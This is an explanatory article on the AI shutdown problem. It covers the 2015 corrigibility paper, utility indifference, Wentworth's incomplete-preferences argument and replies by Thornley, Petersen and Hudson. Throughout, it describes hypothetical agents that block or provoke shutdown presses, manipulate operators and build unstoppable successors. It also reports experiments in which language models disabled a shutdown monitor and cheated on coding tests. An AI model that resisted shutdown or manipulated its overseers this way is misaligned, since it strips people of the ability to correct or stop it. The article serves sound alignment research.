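# Wentworth's "What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem" and incentives to manipulate the shutdown button

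## The shutdown button and the 2015 attempt to make an agent indifferent to it

The shutdown problem is the task of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and is otherwise useful. It is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what their makers intend. It arises only when an agent is capable enough to foresee its own shutdown and do something about it, such as disabling the button or talking its operators out of pressing it. Researchers have been proposing designs since 2010. In *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher John Wentworth diagnoses why the early ones failed.

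Most of these designs start from an expected utility maximiser. Such an agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. For example, an action with a 50% chance of a utility of 10 and a 50% chance of 0 has a total of 5.

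Almost every version of this recipe gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, even though the recipe doesn't mention survival. An agent whose utility counts paperclips will make no more of them once it is off, so lowering the chance of shutdown usually raises its total. Programmers can't solve this by writing a shutdown routine into the code. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, explains that an agent that can edit its own code, and still chooses by counting paperclips, will work out that the routine reduces the number of paperclips and delete it.

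*Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, gave the shutdown problem its standard form. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. A corrigible agent also doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs its safety mechanisms or at least reports that they have broken, and builds only corrigible successors. Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown button as a small formal case of corrigibility, and did not expect anyone to add one to a real system.

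They had little time for the obvious remedy, which is to add penalties for deception or for blocking the button. An agent that stands to gain from deceiving people, and pays a fine for whatever meets the definition of deception, has reason to look for deceptions outside the definition. Even if the search fails, somebody has built a machine that runs it. Their comparison was a toaster that burns the bread: nobody sensible fixes it by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil. They wanted an agent without the incentive in the first place, and they asked five things of its utility function:

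1. It gives the agent reason to shut down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent reason to build sub-agents and successors only if those obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its ordinary task.

In the 2015 model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, then acts again. The programmers supply one utility function for the ordinary task and another for shutting down. They include the button because the task function may well contain mistakes. The remaining problem is how to combine the two functions.

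### Why joining the two goals fails

A simple design gives the agent the task utility if nobody presses the button and the shutdown utility if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can leave the button alone, or it can manipulate the chance of a press, lowering it to 10% or raising it to 90%, which reduces the task's value by 1. Its expected utility then depends on the utility the programmers assigned to shutdown.

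| Shutdown pays | Leave the button alone | Block the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutdown is 0, the agent blocks the button, giving up a point of the task for a nine-in-ten chance of finishing it. If the reward is 20, it arranges a press. It gets on with its work only if the reward is 10. Soares and colleagues proved (in their Theorems 1 and 2) that for any manipulation of this kind, some reward is low enough to make the agent block the press, and some reward is high enough to make it cause one. An agent that seeks its own shutdown can be dangerous, because if it cannot reach the button, it can still get people to press it by doing something alarming enough.

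The reward for shutting down does not have to be exactly 10. If manipulating the button lowers the agent's utility by 1, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 leaves it with no incentive to do so. If manipulation lowers its utility by only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, so the utilities of shutting down and continuing have to match almost exactly. They also have to stay matched as the agent's circumstances change. If the agent wins a lottery, it can do far more for its task, and the old reward for shutting down is now too low. After a setback, the same reward is too high, and the agent tries to get the button pressed.

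### The correction term

Armstrong (2010) had already suggested a way to keep the balance in *Utility indifference*. The paper starts from a cruder safeguard, a person with a finger on a detonator who will destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that minds being destroyed would first seize the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed choosing a random event, ideally a quantum measurement, and letting one of its two results set off the explosives. The programmers then correct the AI's utility so that it expects the same utility from either result. Among worlds that share the same history up to the event, they subtract the average utility of those where the event goes one way and add the average of those where it goes the other. They don't need to understand what the AI values. If the AI defects, it will probably leave the explosives alone, because seizing them would complicate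 its plan and gain it nothing. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because its odds don't change, and he warned that an AI that redesigns itself might undo the arrangement.

The 2015 paper puts the button where the random event was. The agent gets its task utility if the button stays unpressed. After a press it gets its shutdown utility plus a correction, f(a₁), which depends on its first action a₁:

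f(a₁) = E[task utility | no press, a₁] − E[shutdown utility | press, a₁]

E is the expected value given what follows the bar. The first part adds the task value the agent would lose if the button were pressed, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. In the running example, where shutdown is worth 0, the correction is 10 if the agent leaves the button alone and 9 if it manipulates it. Its expected total is therefore also 10 or 9, whatever the chance of a press.

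Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down after a press (Theorem 3), because by then its first action has fixed the correction and nothing it does next can change it. They also proved that the agent will accept no loss on the task, however small, merely to shift the odds of a press (Theorem 4). Until it observes the button, it acts exactly like a pure task maximiser that believes nobody will press it (Theorem 5). The agent need not believe this itself, because the correction makes every pressed world worth what the unpressed ones are worth on average, so the pressed worlds don't affect its choice. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a LessWrong explainer, illustrates this with a casino game. A gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue one, and a coin decides which box the gambler keeps. The attendant promises to top up the blue box to match the red, so the gambler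 puts everything in the red box.

### Unstoppable successors and managed news

The empty blue box is the first failure. Suppose the agent must write software to run the heavy machinery on a construction project. Software that ignores shutdown commands is slightly quicker to write, so the task scores 10.01 instead of 10. But if someone presses the button, machines that won't stop are a disaster, and the shutdown utility is −1,000 instead of 0. The correction for the careless choice is then 10.01 + 1,000, so the agent's total after a press is still 10.01. A worse disaster would be offset by a larger correction. By Theorem 6, the agent takes the careless option however small the gain to the task and however large the loss after a press. It is equally careless with its own shutdown code when it rewrites itself. Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with the matching argument against Armstrong's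 original scheme, and traces the fault to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility.

Soares and colleagues thought this failure was harder to repair because it follows from something they had asked for. A pure task maximiser would build the unstoppable machines, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until the button is pressed will build them too. The requirement about successors conflicts with the requirement to pursue the task, and somebody has to decide how much of the task the agent should give up to stay stoppable. That amount needs a limit, because otherwise the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

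The other failure is that the agent has an incentive to make the button press depend on luck. Suppose the task utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin has an expected utility of 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected task utility *given no press* is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 when the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10 and watching at 5, so it builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of the coin landing tails.

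Soares and colleagues called this managing the news, a phrase they took from an old complaint about decision theories that value an act as evidence of good fortune. On a larger scale, such an agent takes wild gambles and has itself switched off in all but the best outcomes. If it has no access to the button, it can commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people will press the button. Conversely, if the programmers tend to press the button when the agent has had what it regards as very good news, the agent has reason to change the programmers.

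This failure looked easier to fix. They suggested replacing the conditional question (what is the task worth in cases where nobody presses the button?) with a counterfactual one (given how the coin actually landed, what would the task have been worth if nobody had pressed it?). Tails is then worth 0 with or without the arm, so there is no reason to build it. They left the details to later work, along with the question of what "shutting down" should mean for an agent that is halfway through a building and has cranes moving. They also allowed that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether, but they did not have an alternative.

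### Later repairs

Some later researchers treated the odd reasoning as useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) lists "effective disbelief", acting as if an event could never happen, among the things a designer might want. Others kept trying to fix the correction. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that meets six corrigibility requirements under stated conditions, but acknowledges that an agent can satisfy all six and still lobby its operators for other reasons.

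Carey and Everitt (2023) reviewed this line of work in *Human Control* and found no method that made an agent accept correction across even plausible toy examples. They objected that utility indifference gives an agent no reason to keep its successors stoppable, to maintain equipment it would use only while shutting down, or to make sure that its overseer gives the right instruction. They rated causal indifference, a 2016 variant by Jessica Taylor, more highly. A causally indifferent agent plans both for the button being pressed and for it not being pressed, and treats each as an outside event that its own actions cannot make more likely. This agent does have a reason to keep its successors stoppable.

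Both kinds of agent still fail in one of Carey and Everitt's examples. An operator wants the AI shut down half the time and asks for shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the AI has manipulated them, in which case they may fail to ask. Manipulation also raises the AI's ordinary reward, so the AI manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever the misled operator tells it. The AI is indifferent to the button, but the operator has still lost control of the AI. Carey and Everitt's remedy was to require directly that the human stays able to judge when shutdown is needed. To specify that, a designer would need the human's true utility function, and they admitted that a designer who had it could simply build an agent to maximise it.

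Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utilities in strict order instead of adding them together. The ordinary task comes last, so it only decides between acts that tie on everything above it. An agent that follows this ranking would accept any loss on the task to stay corrigible, which is uncomfortably close to the "at all costs" reading that the 2015 paper warned against.

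In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Hudson proposes letting the agent refuse shutdown without penalty. A companion post, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, compares this to relabelling the "Shutdown" button "Please Shut Down". An agent that can freely refuse has no reason to spend resources on blocking the button. Hudson also changes the agent's reward. For each action, the agent predicts how well its original goal would do if it took that action and refused any shutdown request. It receives that figure as its reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. Because the agent receives this reward when it chooses and cares about nothing later, it gains nothing by staying switched on.

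In the running example, with a bonus of 0.1, working normally earns 10 if the agent refuses the press and 10.1 if it accepts. Blocking or provoking a press takes away 1, leaving at most 9.1. The bonus does not depend on a request arriving, so the agent has no reason to provoke one. The agent also gains nothing from the coin and the arm. Its prediction assumes that it refuses the press, not that the press never happens, so tails still counts and the expected value with the arm stays at 5.

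In a revised version, Hudson (2026) claims to meet all five of the 2015 requirements except the one about successors, which an extension covers. The extension lets the agent refuse on behalf of its descendants and penalises it heavily for creating any that are not corrigible. It assumes a known list of the actions that would create such descendants. Hudson's main theorem is that the transformed goal does not reduce performance until the first shutdown request. The theorem holds for goals that place no value on the agent's own goal as such, in a world that responds to the agent's actions but not to its goal.

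Hudson tested the idea in small grid worlds and on language models. In the first grid world, an agent had to cross a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in about 90% of runs, while agents trained with four other methods all did so in less than 10%. The language models faced coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed the plan. When they were told to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt included the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still cheated on the tests about 90% of the time, which is expected because the method makes an agent stoppable without improving its aims. Hudson gave these models the goal as a written instruction and has not yet trained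 a language model to have it.

The approach has limitations that the theorem does not cover. The agent must really be able to refuse shutdown, so its developers must sometimes let a refusal stand during training, although Hudson conjectures that the frequency could fall towards zero. Blocking the button must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or it has no reason not to block it. The protection covers only the shutdown channels that the designers have designated, and the agent may still resist a shutdown that comes by another route. The agent must also choose actions based on what they cause, not what they are evidence of. Hudson expects ordinary training to produce this behavior but cannot guarantee it. And because the agent still plans as though it will refuse every request, it has no more reason than its 2015 predecessor to put resources into keeping the button working.

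## Wentworth's argument that a shutdownable agent needs incomplete preferences, which tend to become complete

Wentworth's post grew out of a contest in which AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for progress on two alignment problems, including the shutdown problem as Soares and colleagues had posed it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley entered a proposal to build agents with incomplete preferences. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option ends indifference, so someone who is indifferent between two £10 notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny. But someone torn between a career in law and a career in music will probably still be torn if the law firm adds £10 to the salary. Such a person has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to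 one of the options, and so has incomplete preferences.

Wentworth had already changed his mind about such preferences. In a post four years earlier, he had argued that a market of utility-maximising traders can avoid wasting money without maximising any utility of its own, because the market's preferences are incomplete. Nate Soares then persuaded him that the traders would have reason to sign contracts with each other until the market's preferences became complete. Neither of them developed the idea further until Thornley's entry made it relevant. Wentworth and David Lorell set it out in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) and concluded that incomplete preferences would not keep an agent shutdownable unless somebody found a way round the argument.

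Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Wentworth, trying to pin down in the comments what a shutdown proposal has to achieve, arrived at an explanation of why the problem is hard. That explanation became Level 1 of *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, and the contract argument became Level 2.

### Level 1: no single scale fits the wanted behaviour

Wentworth works with revealed preferences, which an observer reads off from what an agent will and will not spend resources to bring about. Suppose an agent makes paperclips, and consider three outcomes:

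- A1: nobody presses the button, and the agent makes 100 paperclips.
- A2: nobody presses the button, and the agent makes 200 paperclips.
- B1: somebody presses the button, and the agent shuts down.

Making paperclips is the agent's on-goal, Wentworth's name for what it should pursue while the button is unpressed. A useful agent will therefore spend resources to get A2 instead of A1. It should spend nothing to cause a press, which would turn A1 or A2 into B1, or to prevent one, which would turn B1 into A1 or A2.

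Suppose each outcome had a utility. The agent won't pay to move between A1 and B1 in either direction, so they would have the same utility. The same is true of A2 and B1. A1 and A2 would then have the same utility too, but the agent pays to get from A1 to A2. No set of utilities fits these choices, so the agent's preferences must contain a gap.

Wentworth uses "no preference" to mean that the agent won't give up either outcome to get the other. Some writers take the phrase to mean that the agent picks at random, which would not help here, because an agent that chooses at random whether to block its button will sometimes block it. Many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and Wentworth claims only that every set that explains this behaviour is incomplete. He adds that training an agent on a single reward number presumably cannot produce incomplete preferences.

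The argument has a gap when there are only three outcomes, since an agent may decline to make a change simply because the gain is too small. Suppose it ignores any gain below a threshold c = 1, and its utilities are 9.1 for A1, 10 for B1 and 10.9 for A2. Turning A1 into B1, or B1 into A2, gains only 0.9, so the agent makes neither change. Turning A1 into A2 gains 1.8, so it makes that one. This agent behaves exactly as wanted even though its preferences are complete. In general, A1 and A2 can lie up to 2c apart before the agent starts making a change it should ignore. The 2015 example had a range of safe shutdown rewards for the same reason.

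Wentworth allows for this by requiring that the agent's opportunities jump between "enough different" pairs of pressed and unpressed outcomes. If we add an outcome A3, in which nobody presses the button and the agent makes 300 paperclips, with a utility of 12.7, then turning B1 into A3 gains 2.7, and the agent will block the button to get it. For the agent to leave the button alone, every unpressed outcome it might reach has to fit inside a band 2c wide. A designer could widen the band by raising c, but the agent would then ignore more chances to do its job better. To cover a range of 10, c must be at least 5, and an agent with that threshold passes up any improvement at its task worth less than 5.

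The argument also assumes that preferences are transitive. Without transitivity, A1 could rank equally with B1, and B1 with A2, while A1 and A2 still ranked differently. Wentworth mentions this possibility in a footnote but doesn't explore it, calling it "much wilder territory".

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley commented that Level 1 was exactly right and that one of his own theorems made a similar point. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three results about agents that need not be expected utility maximisers.

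The Second Theorem is the one closest to Level 1. It covers agents whose preferences are complete and transitive, and whose preference between two options never depends on which other options are available (Thornley calls this Option Set Independence). If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then whenever it prefers a third option to X, it also prefers that option to Y. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. For each short run, there is then at most one long run where the agent lacks a preference between the two, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings. In the other 30 or more, it either prefers to be shut down early or prefers not to be.

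The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where these choices affect only the odds of a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers the outcome with a press. The proof needs several further conditions, most of them modest. For example, the agent must think one step ahead and want better odds of getting what it prefers.

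Tampering usually requires the agent to give something up, and the Third Theorem addresses the hope that this will deter it. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and sees no value in staying on for a day in which it discovers nothing. It will give up today's 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent will give up more, but an agent with no patience is not very useful.

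A designer could try changing only the agent's attitude to tampering, by training it to dislike tampering. This would widen the band around B1 without making the agent less interested in its task. Thornley doubts that such training would be reliable. An agent that has learned not to block the button may still build a decoy button or persuade its operators not to press the real one. And a dislike strong enough for every situation in training may be too weak when the agent meets a far bigger opportunity.

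### Two agents that seem to escape Level 1

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reached a related result with a different argument. In their model, a robot chooses whether to shut down and how to handle its task, and it tries to satisfy a human's preferences about both. If the human's preferences about shutdown and about the task do not depend on each other, the utility is a sum of two parts. They proved that the robot can then be trusted neither to block an ordered shutdown nor to cause one that nobody ordered, unless the value of shutting down depends on the human's order.

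They also gave a utility function that works. It adds a bonus whenever the robot follows the human's order, and the bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. The bonus has to grow as tasks are added, but an infinite bonus would leave the robot unable to tell one obedient act from another. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank obedience strictly above the task, much as Nayebi does, and use the task only to choose between equally obedient acts.

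This ranking is complete. The incomplete preferences in their title belong to the human, who may be unable to compare two answers and should not have to pretend otherwise. Their robot avoids Level 1 because an ordered shutdown and an unordered one have different values, so there is no single B1. The setup takes the order as given. A robot that could influence the order would have a reason to. Obeying either order earns the same top rank, so its preference between the orders would depend on the task.

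Wentworth does not compare Level 1 with utility indifference, but the 2015 agent looks like a counterexample. It maximises expected utility, works to turn A1 into A2, and gives up nothing to change the odds of a press. This works because the correction term that Armstrong introduced makes the value of being shut down track the agent's prospects. Say A1 is worth 10 and A2 is worth 12. An agent on course for A1 values a shutdown at 10, and once its prospects improve to A2, it values the same shutdown at 12. B1 therefore has no fixed value that would have to equal both 10 and 12. This fits Thornley's classification, since he notes that an agent with the correction term violates Option Set Independence.

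So Level 1 rules out complete preferences only for an agent that values an outcome the same way regardless of what it might have had instead. But dropping that condition also gives the 2015 agent its reason to build the mechanical arm.

### Level 2: the gaps close by way of the button

The natural response to Level 1 is to build an agent with the gap, one that prefers A2 to A1 but has no preference between B1 and either of them. Wentworth then argues that a capable agent with these preferences has a reason to close the gap and can do so by manipulating the button.

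The argument comes from Wentworth and Lorell, who illustrate it with an example about pizza. John and David share one pizza, and strangers offer to swap it for another. John and David can each veto a swap. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. They can therefore be stuck with mushroom even though both would rather have pepperoni.

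Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract. John agrees to allow trades of mushroom for anchovy, and David agrees to allow trades of anchovy for pepperoni. If offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy, David loses too much anchovy, so they let chance decide whether each promise takes effect. With the right probabilities, they expect to end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both. As a pair, they now behave as if they had complete preferences, ranking pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

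Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a bargain is available whenever an agent prefers one state to another and has no preference between a third state and either of them. The probabilities are chosen to keep the third state as common as it was before. If it would become more or less common when both promises always take effect, the promise responsible is made to take effect less often, until the third state returns to its old frequency. If an agent's preferences contain no such trio of states, a utility function can represent them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent free to make these commitments will become a utility maximiser.

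In the shutdown case, A1 replaces mushroom, A2 replaces pepperoni and B1 replaces anchovy. Suppose that if the agent leaves the button alone, 100 cases divide into 40 of A1, 10 of A2 and 50 of B1. The agent also expects that it could get someone to press the button in all 40 A1 cases, which would give B1, and stop the press in 30 of the 50 B1 cases, which would give A2. It would turn down any of these opportunities if offered only that one. But it can commit in advance to stopping the press whenever it can, and to causing a press in three quarters of the A1 cases.

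| Outcome | Button left alone | Change | After the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (unpressed, 100 paperclips) | 40 | −30 | 10 |
| A2 (unpressed, 200 paperclips) | 10 | +30 | 40 |
| B1 (pressed) | 50 | +30 −30 | 50 |

The button is pressed as often as before, and 30 of the poorer unpressed outcomes have become good ones, so the agent has done better by its own preferences, provided the extra paperclips outweigh what it loses by interfering. In practice, such an agent might get itself switched off when materials are short and talk its operators out of pressing the button when materials are plentiful. Petersen calls this trammelling, which happens when repeated or planned choices lead an agent with incomplete preferences to act as if its preferences were complete. This agent acts as if it ranked A2 above B1 and B1 above A1.

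One reader of *What's hard about the shutdown problem* asked why trammelling matters if the chance of a press stays the same. The reply was that people want the button so they can choose whether to press it. In the example, the agent shuts down in 30 cases where they would have let it run, and keeps running in another 30 where they would have stopped it. The agent has overridden them in 60 of 100 cases, and counting the presses would not reveal this. Wentworth suspected that a remedy would have to account for what the agent causes as well as how often each outcome occurs.

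Both moves can also happen within a single run. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* imagined an agent that arranges to reactivate itself when conditions are better, then goes inactive to avoid detection. An agent that refuses such a plan because the shutdown button is pressed during part of it gives up a sure gain.

### What the contract takes for granted

Wentworth and Lorell presented their argument as an intuitive sketch and listed some of its weak points. The argument only works if the agent can bind itself, through a contract, a precommitment or a change to its own code. If it cannot, it considers each opportunity separately and turns it down. Wentworth grants that an agent that is not very smart can keep the gaps in its preferences. It is difficult to build one that keeps them without severe limits on what it can do or on the world it acts in.

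John and David must also agree on which offers are likely. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although bets or insurance between them might still make a deal possible. A single agent has only one set of beliefs, but it still needs a good estimate of its opportunities. If it could stop the press in only 20 of the B1 cases, the commitment above would leave 10 cases of A1, 30 of A2 and 60 of B1. The agent does not prefer that to leaving the button alone, so it would have tampered with the button without achieving what it wanted.

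The strangest assumption is that John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the immediate swap when they trade, so they never accept a worse pizza now in the hope of exchanging it for a better one later. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia. They think it could still describe real systems, such as an agent that chooses shortsightedly but whose preferences a designer or training process has tuned for long-run results.

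They also expect the argument to hold if John and David value each pizza by what they could later trade it for. Those values would change as time ran out and news about the offers came in, so the contract would have to set a policy for responding to events instead of a fixed ranking of pizzas. Petersen disputes the shortsighted trading rule and proposes a decision rule that has the agent compare whole plans.

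## The reply that an agent's preferences can stay incomplete

Petersen and Thornley both accept that a shutdownable agent needs a preferential gap, but they deny that a capable agent will close it in a harmful way. Petersen argues from how the agent plans, and Thornley from a preference that should make the agent leave the button alone.

### Comparing whole plans

An agent with gaps in its preferences seems easy to exploit. Suppose it has A2 (button unpressed, 200 paperclips) and is offered a swap for B1 (button pressed, agent shut down). It has no preference between them, so it may accept. If it is then offered A1 (button unpressed, 100 paperclips) for B1, it may accept that too. It has then traded A2 for A1, which it likes less. If completing its preferences were the only way to avoid such losses, a capable agent would have good reason to complete them.

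*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes another approach, a decision rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It first rules out every plan that it likes less than another available plan, then avoids any remaining plan that was worse than an earlier alternative. It may follow any plan that is left. In the example, taking both swaps is worse than keeping A2, so the agent either keeps A2 or swaps once and stops at B1.

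Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it doesn't know what will happen. The proof covers agents that reconsider at every step, reason backwards from the last choice, or fix a plan at the start. Petersen also rejected Wentworth and Lorell's assumptions that an agent trades shortsightedly and that it keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative.

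Petersen and Eric Chen argue that the rule does not complete the agent's preferences in practice, at least when the agent can foresee its choices. They imagine a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict which one it will reach, but that doesn't mean the mule preferred it, because both were acceptable when it set off.

Unforeseen choices can cause some trammelling. Suppose the agent swaps A2 for B1, expecting no further offers, and is then offered A1. It has to refuse, because it could have had A2, so it now acts as if it preferred B1 to A1. Petersen proved that this effect has a limit. If outcomes fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes, its choice stays open between at least as many outcomes as there are classes, however many surprises arrive.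 With one class of pressed outcomes and one of unpressed outcomes, the best of each remain, which here are A2 and B1. The proof leaves out chance events, and the claim about foreseen choices rests on the mule argument, not on a theorem.

### Whether the agent locks in a plan

Wentworth replied that the shutdown problem depends on what the agent does, not on which plans were acceptable at the start. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan when someone turns it on and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The trammelling therefore still happens, but all at the first moment. If the plan ends with the button unpressed, the agent will stop its operators from pressing it.

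Petersen answered that one choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that can choose among A1, A2 and B1 may take B1 today and A2 tomorrow. But Petersen agreed that the rule is not enough for shutdownability, because without further requirements an agent might well choose arbitrarily between having the button pressed and unpressed. Thornley's other principles would have to prevent that.

Wentworth thought he and Petersen were talking about different sets of preferences, since the ones a designer feeds into the decision rule can differ from the ones the agent's behaviour reveals. The shutdown problem requires a gap in the revealed preferences, and a clever decision rule doesn't guarantee one. In *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Wentworth was still unsure whether Petersen had solved this, though in the comments he was "reasonably optimistic" that somebody could. Petersen claimed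 that the revealed preferences are also immune to trammelling. The exchange ended after Wentworth asked for a worked case in which the agent sometimes has the chance to turn A1 into B1 or B1 into A2, and can commit itself in advance.

In the contract argument, the commitment replaced 30 cases of A1 with A2 and left B1 as common as before. Every utility function that fits the agent's preferences ranks A2 above A1, so the commitment has higher expected utility under all of them. The same reasoning suggests that Petersen's rule allows the agent to leave the button alone only if manipulating it makes some outcome worse. Otherwise, the agent would be passing up a sure gain, which the rule forbids.

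### Timestep Dominance

Thornley's long comment under Wentworth's post centers on what an agent gives up by manipulating the button. Thornley grants that an agent that avoids losses by sticking to a plan will sometimes act as if its preferences were complete. He argues that this is harmless, because trammelling turns gaps in the agent's preferences into preferences but does not reverse existing ones.

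His design starts with an agent that has a preferential gap between any two runs of different lengths, where a run is everything the agent does up to its shutdown. He then adds Timestep Dominance, which says that the agent prefers one option to another if the first is at least as good for every possible time of shutdown and better for at least one. In his example, (1, 2, shutdown) is a run in which the agent gets utility 1 at the first timestep and 2 at the second, then shuts down at the third. Blocking the button lowers the agent's utility by 1 at the first timestep but makes a longer run much more likely.

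| | Leave | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown at timestep 2 | (1, shutdown), 90% | (0, shutdown), 10% |
| Shutdown at timestep 3 | (1, 2, shutdown), 10% | (0, 2, shutdown), 90% |
| Expected total utility | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An expected utility maximiser blocks the button, since blocking has an expected utility of 1.8 and leaving it alone has 1.2. An agent that satisfies Timestep Dominance compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Leaving the button alone gives it a utility of 1 instead of 0 if shutdown comes at timestep 2, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes at timestep 3, so it doesn't block the button.

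Trammelling could change this only if the agent came to prefer (0, 2, shutdown) to (1, shutdown). Thornley argues that the agent would form this preference only if it first faced a choice between exactly those two runs, and so assigned zero probability to (1, 2, shutdown). When it later chose between Leave and Block, it would have to assign that run a 10% probability. An agent that updates its beliefs on evidence in the standard way never raises a probability from zero, so he expects competent agents to avoid this situation. He called this argument "all new thinking" and was not yet confident in it.

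### Objections in the comments

One commenter worried that Timestep Dominance would rule out investment, because any sacrifice now for a larger gain later leaves the agent worse off if shutdown comes in between. A person who reasoned this way about death might never go to the store. Thornley replied that the principle applies only when one option is at least as good as the other for every shutdown time. An investment is worse for some shutdown times and better for others, so the agent is free to make it. But he agreed that the agent would need other principles to decide which investments to make, and he did not yet have them.

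Another commenter questioned the assumption that manipulation always requires a sacrifice. An AI working on a long-term plan gets nothing from the plan if it is shut down tomorrow, so diverting computing power from the plan to manipulating the button leaves it no worse off in that case. It may also have idle moments it can use for manipulation. Lying to its operators may take less effort than collecting real data. And if the button will break without maintenance, letting it break saves effort.

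Manipulation that uses no resources is a serious problem for Thornley's design, because Timestep Dominance can favour it. Suppose the agent has a short run if the button is pressed and a long run if it isn't. Wentworth's commitment raises the average output of the long runs from 120 paperclips to 180 and leaves the short runs unchanged. Making the commitment is therefore better if shutdown comes late and equally good if it comes early, so Timestep Dominance favours it.

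If manipulation makes the short runs slightly worse, neither option dominates. The same commenter pointed out that the principle then allows the agent to leave the button alone but doesn't require it to. This is better than certain failure, but the commenter did not find it very reassuring.

The commenter's last worry was that the gap in the agent's preferences has to be exact, but training is approximate. Suppose a person who seems to have no preference between A and B is offered a choice between two coin flips. The first gives A or B, and the second gives A plus a billion dollars or B minus one dollar. Almost anyone would take the second, but an agent with the gap Thornley wants must be able to turn down a trade like that when it involves the button. The commenter thought a mathematical proof might ensure this behaviour, but a random learning process almost certainly would not.

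### From random choice to ignoring the odds of shutdown

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives a fuller version of the design. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, and a trajectory is what this section calls a run. A POST-agent has preferences between many runs of the same length and none between runs of different lengths. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

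Wentworth had set this definition aside because such an agent would sometimes block its button. Thornley answers that a deployed agent never chooses between a run that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long. Blocking the button might cut the chance of an early shutdown from 99% to 1%, but a competent agent won't treat any length as impossible. So its options are all lotteries over the same set of lengths, and POST doesn't require the agent to choose randomly between those.

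Thornley adds a further assumption to show that the agent would leave the button alone. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick your free flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours. You would not pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley expects competent agents to behave the same way, and proves that a POST-agent that does so never gives anything up to shift probability between run lengths. With some more conditions, he derives a principle he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent ignores how likely each length is. It adds up an option's expected utilities given each possible length, and chooses the option with the highest total. In the earlier example, Leave scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Block scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent chooses Leave.

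Neutrality+ also lets an agent invest. Suppose it can have 1 now and 1 later, or nothing now and 5 later. Adding the totals for a short run and a long run, the first option scores 1 + 2 = 3 and the second scores 0 + 5 = 5, so the agent invests. Thornley notes that POST-agents have complete preferences in deployment, where every option leaves every run length possible. But by Wentworth's test their preferences still have a gap, because the agent won't give anything up to turn a short run into a long one or the reverse.

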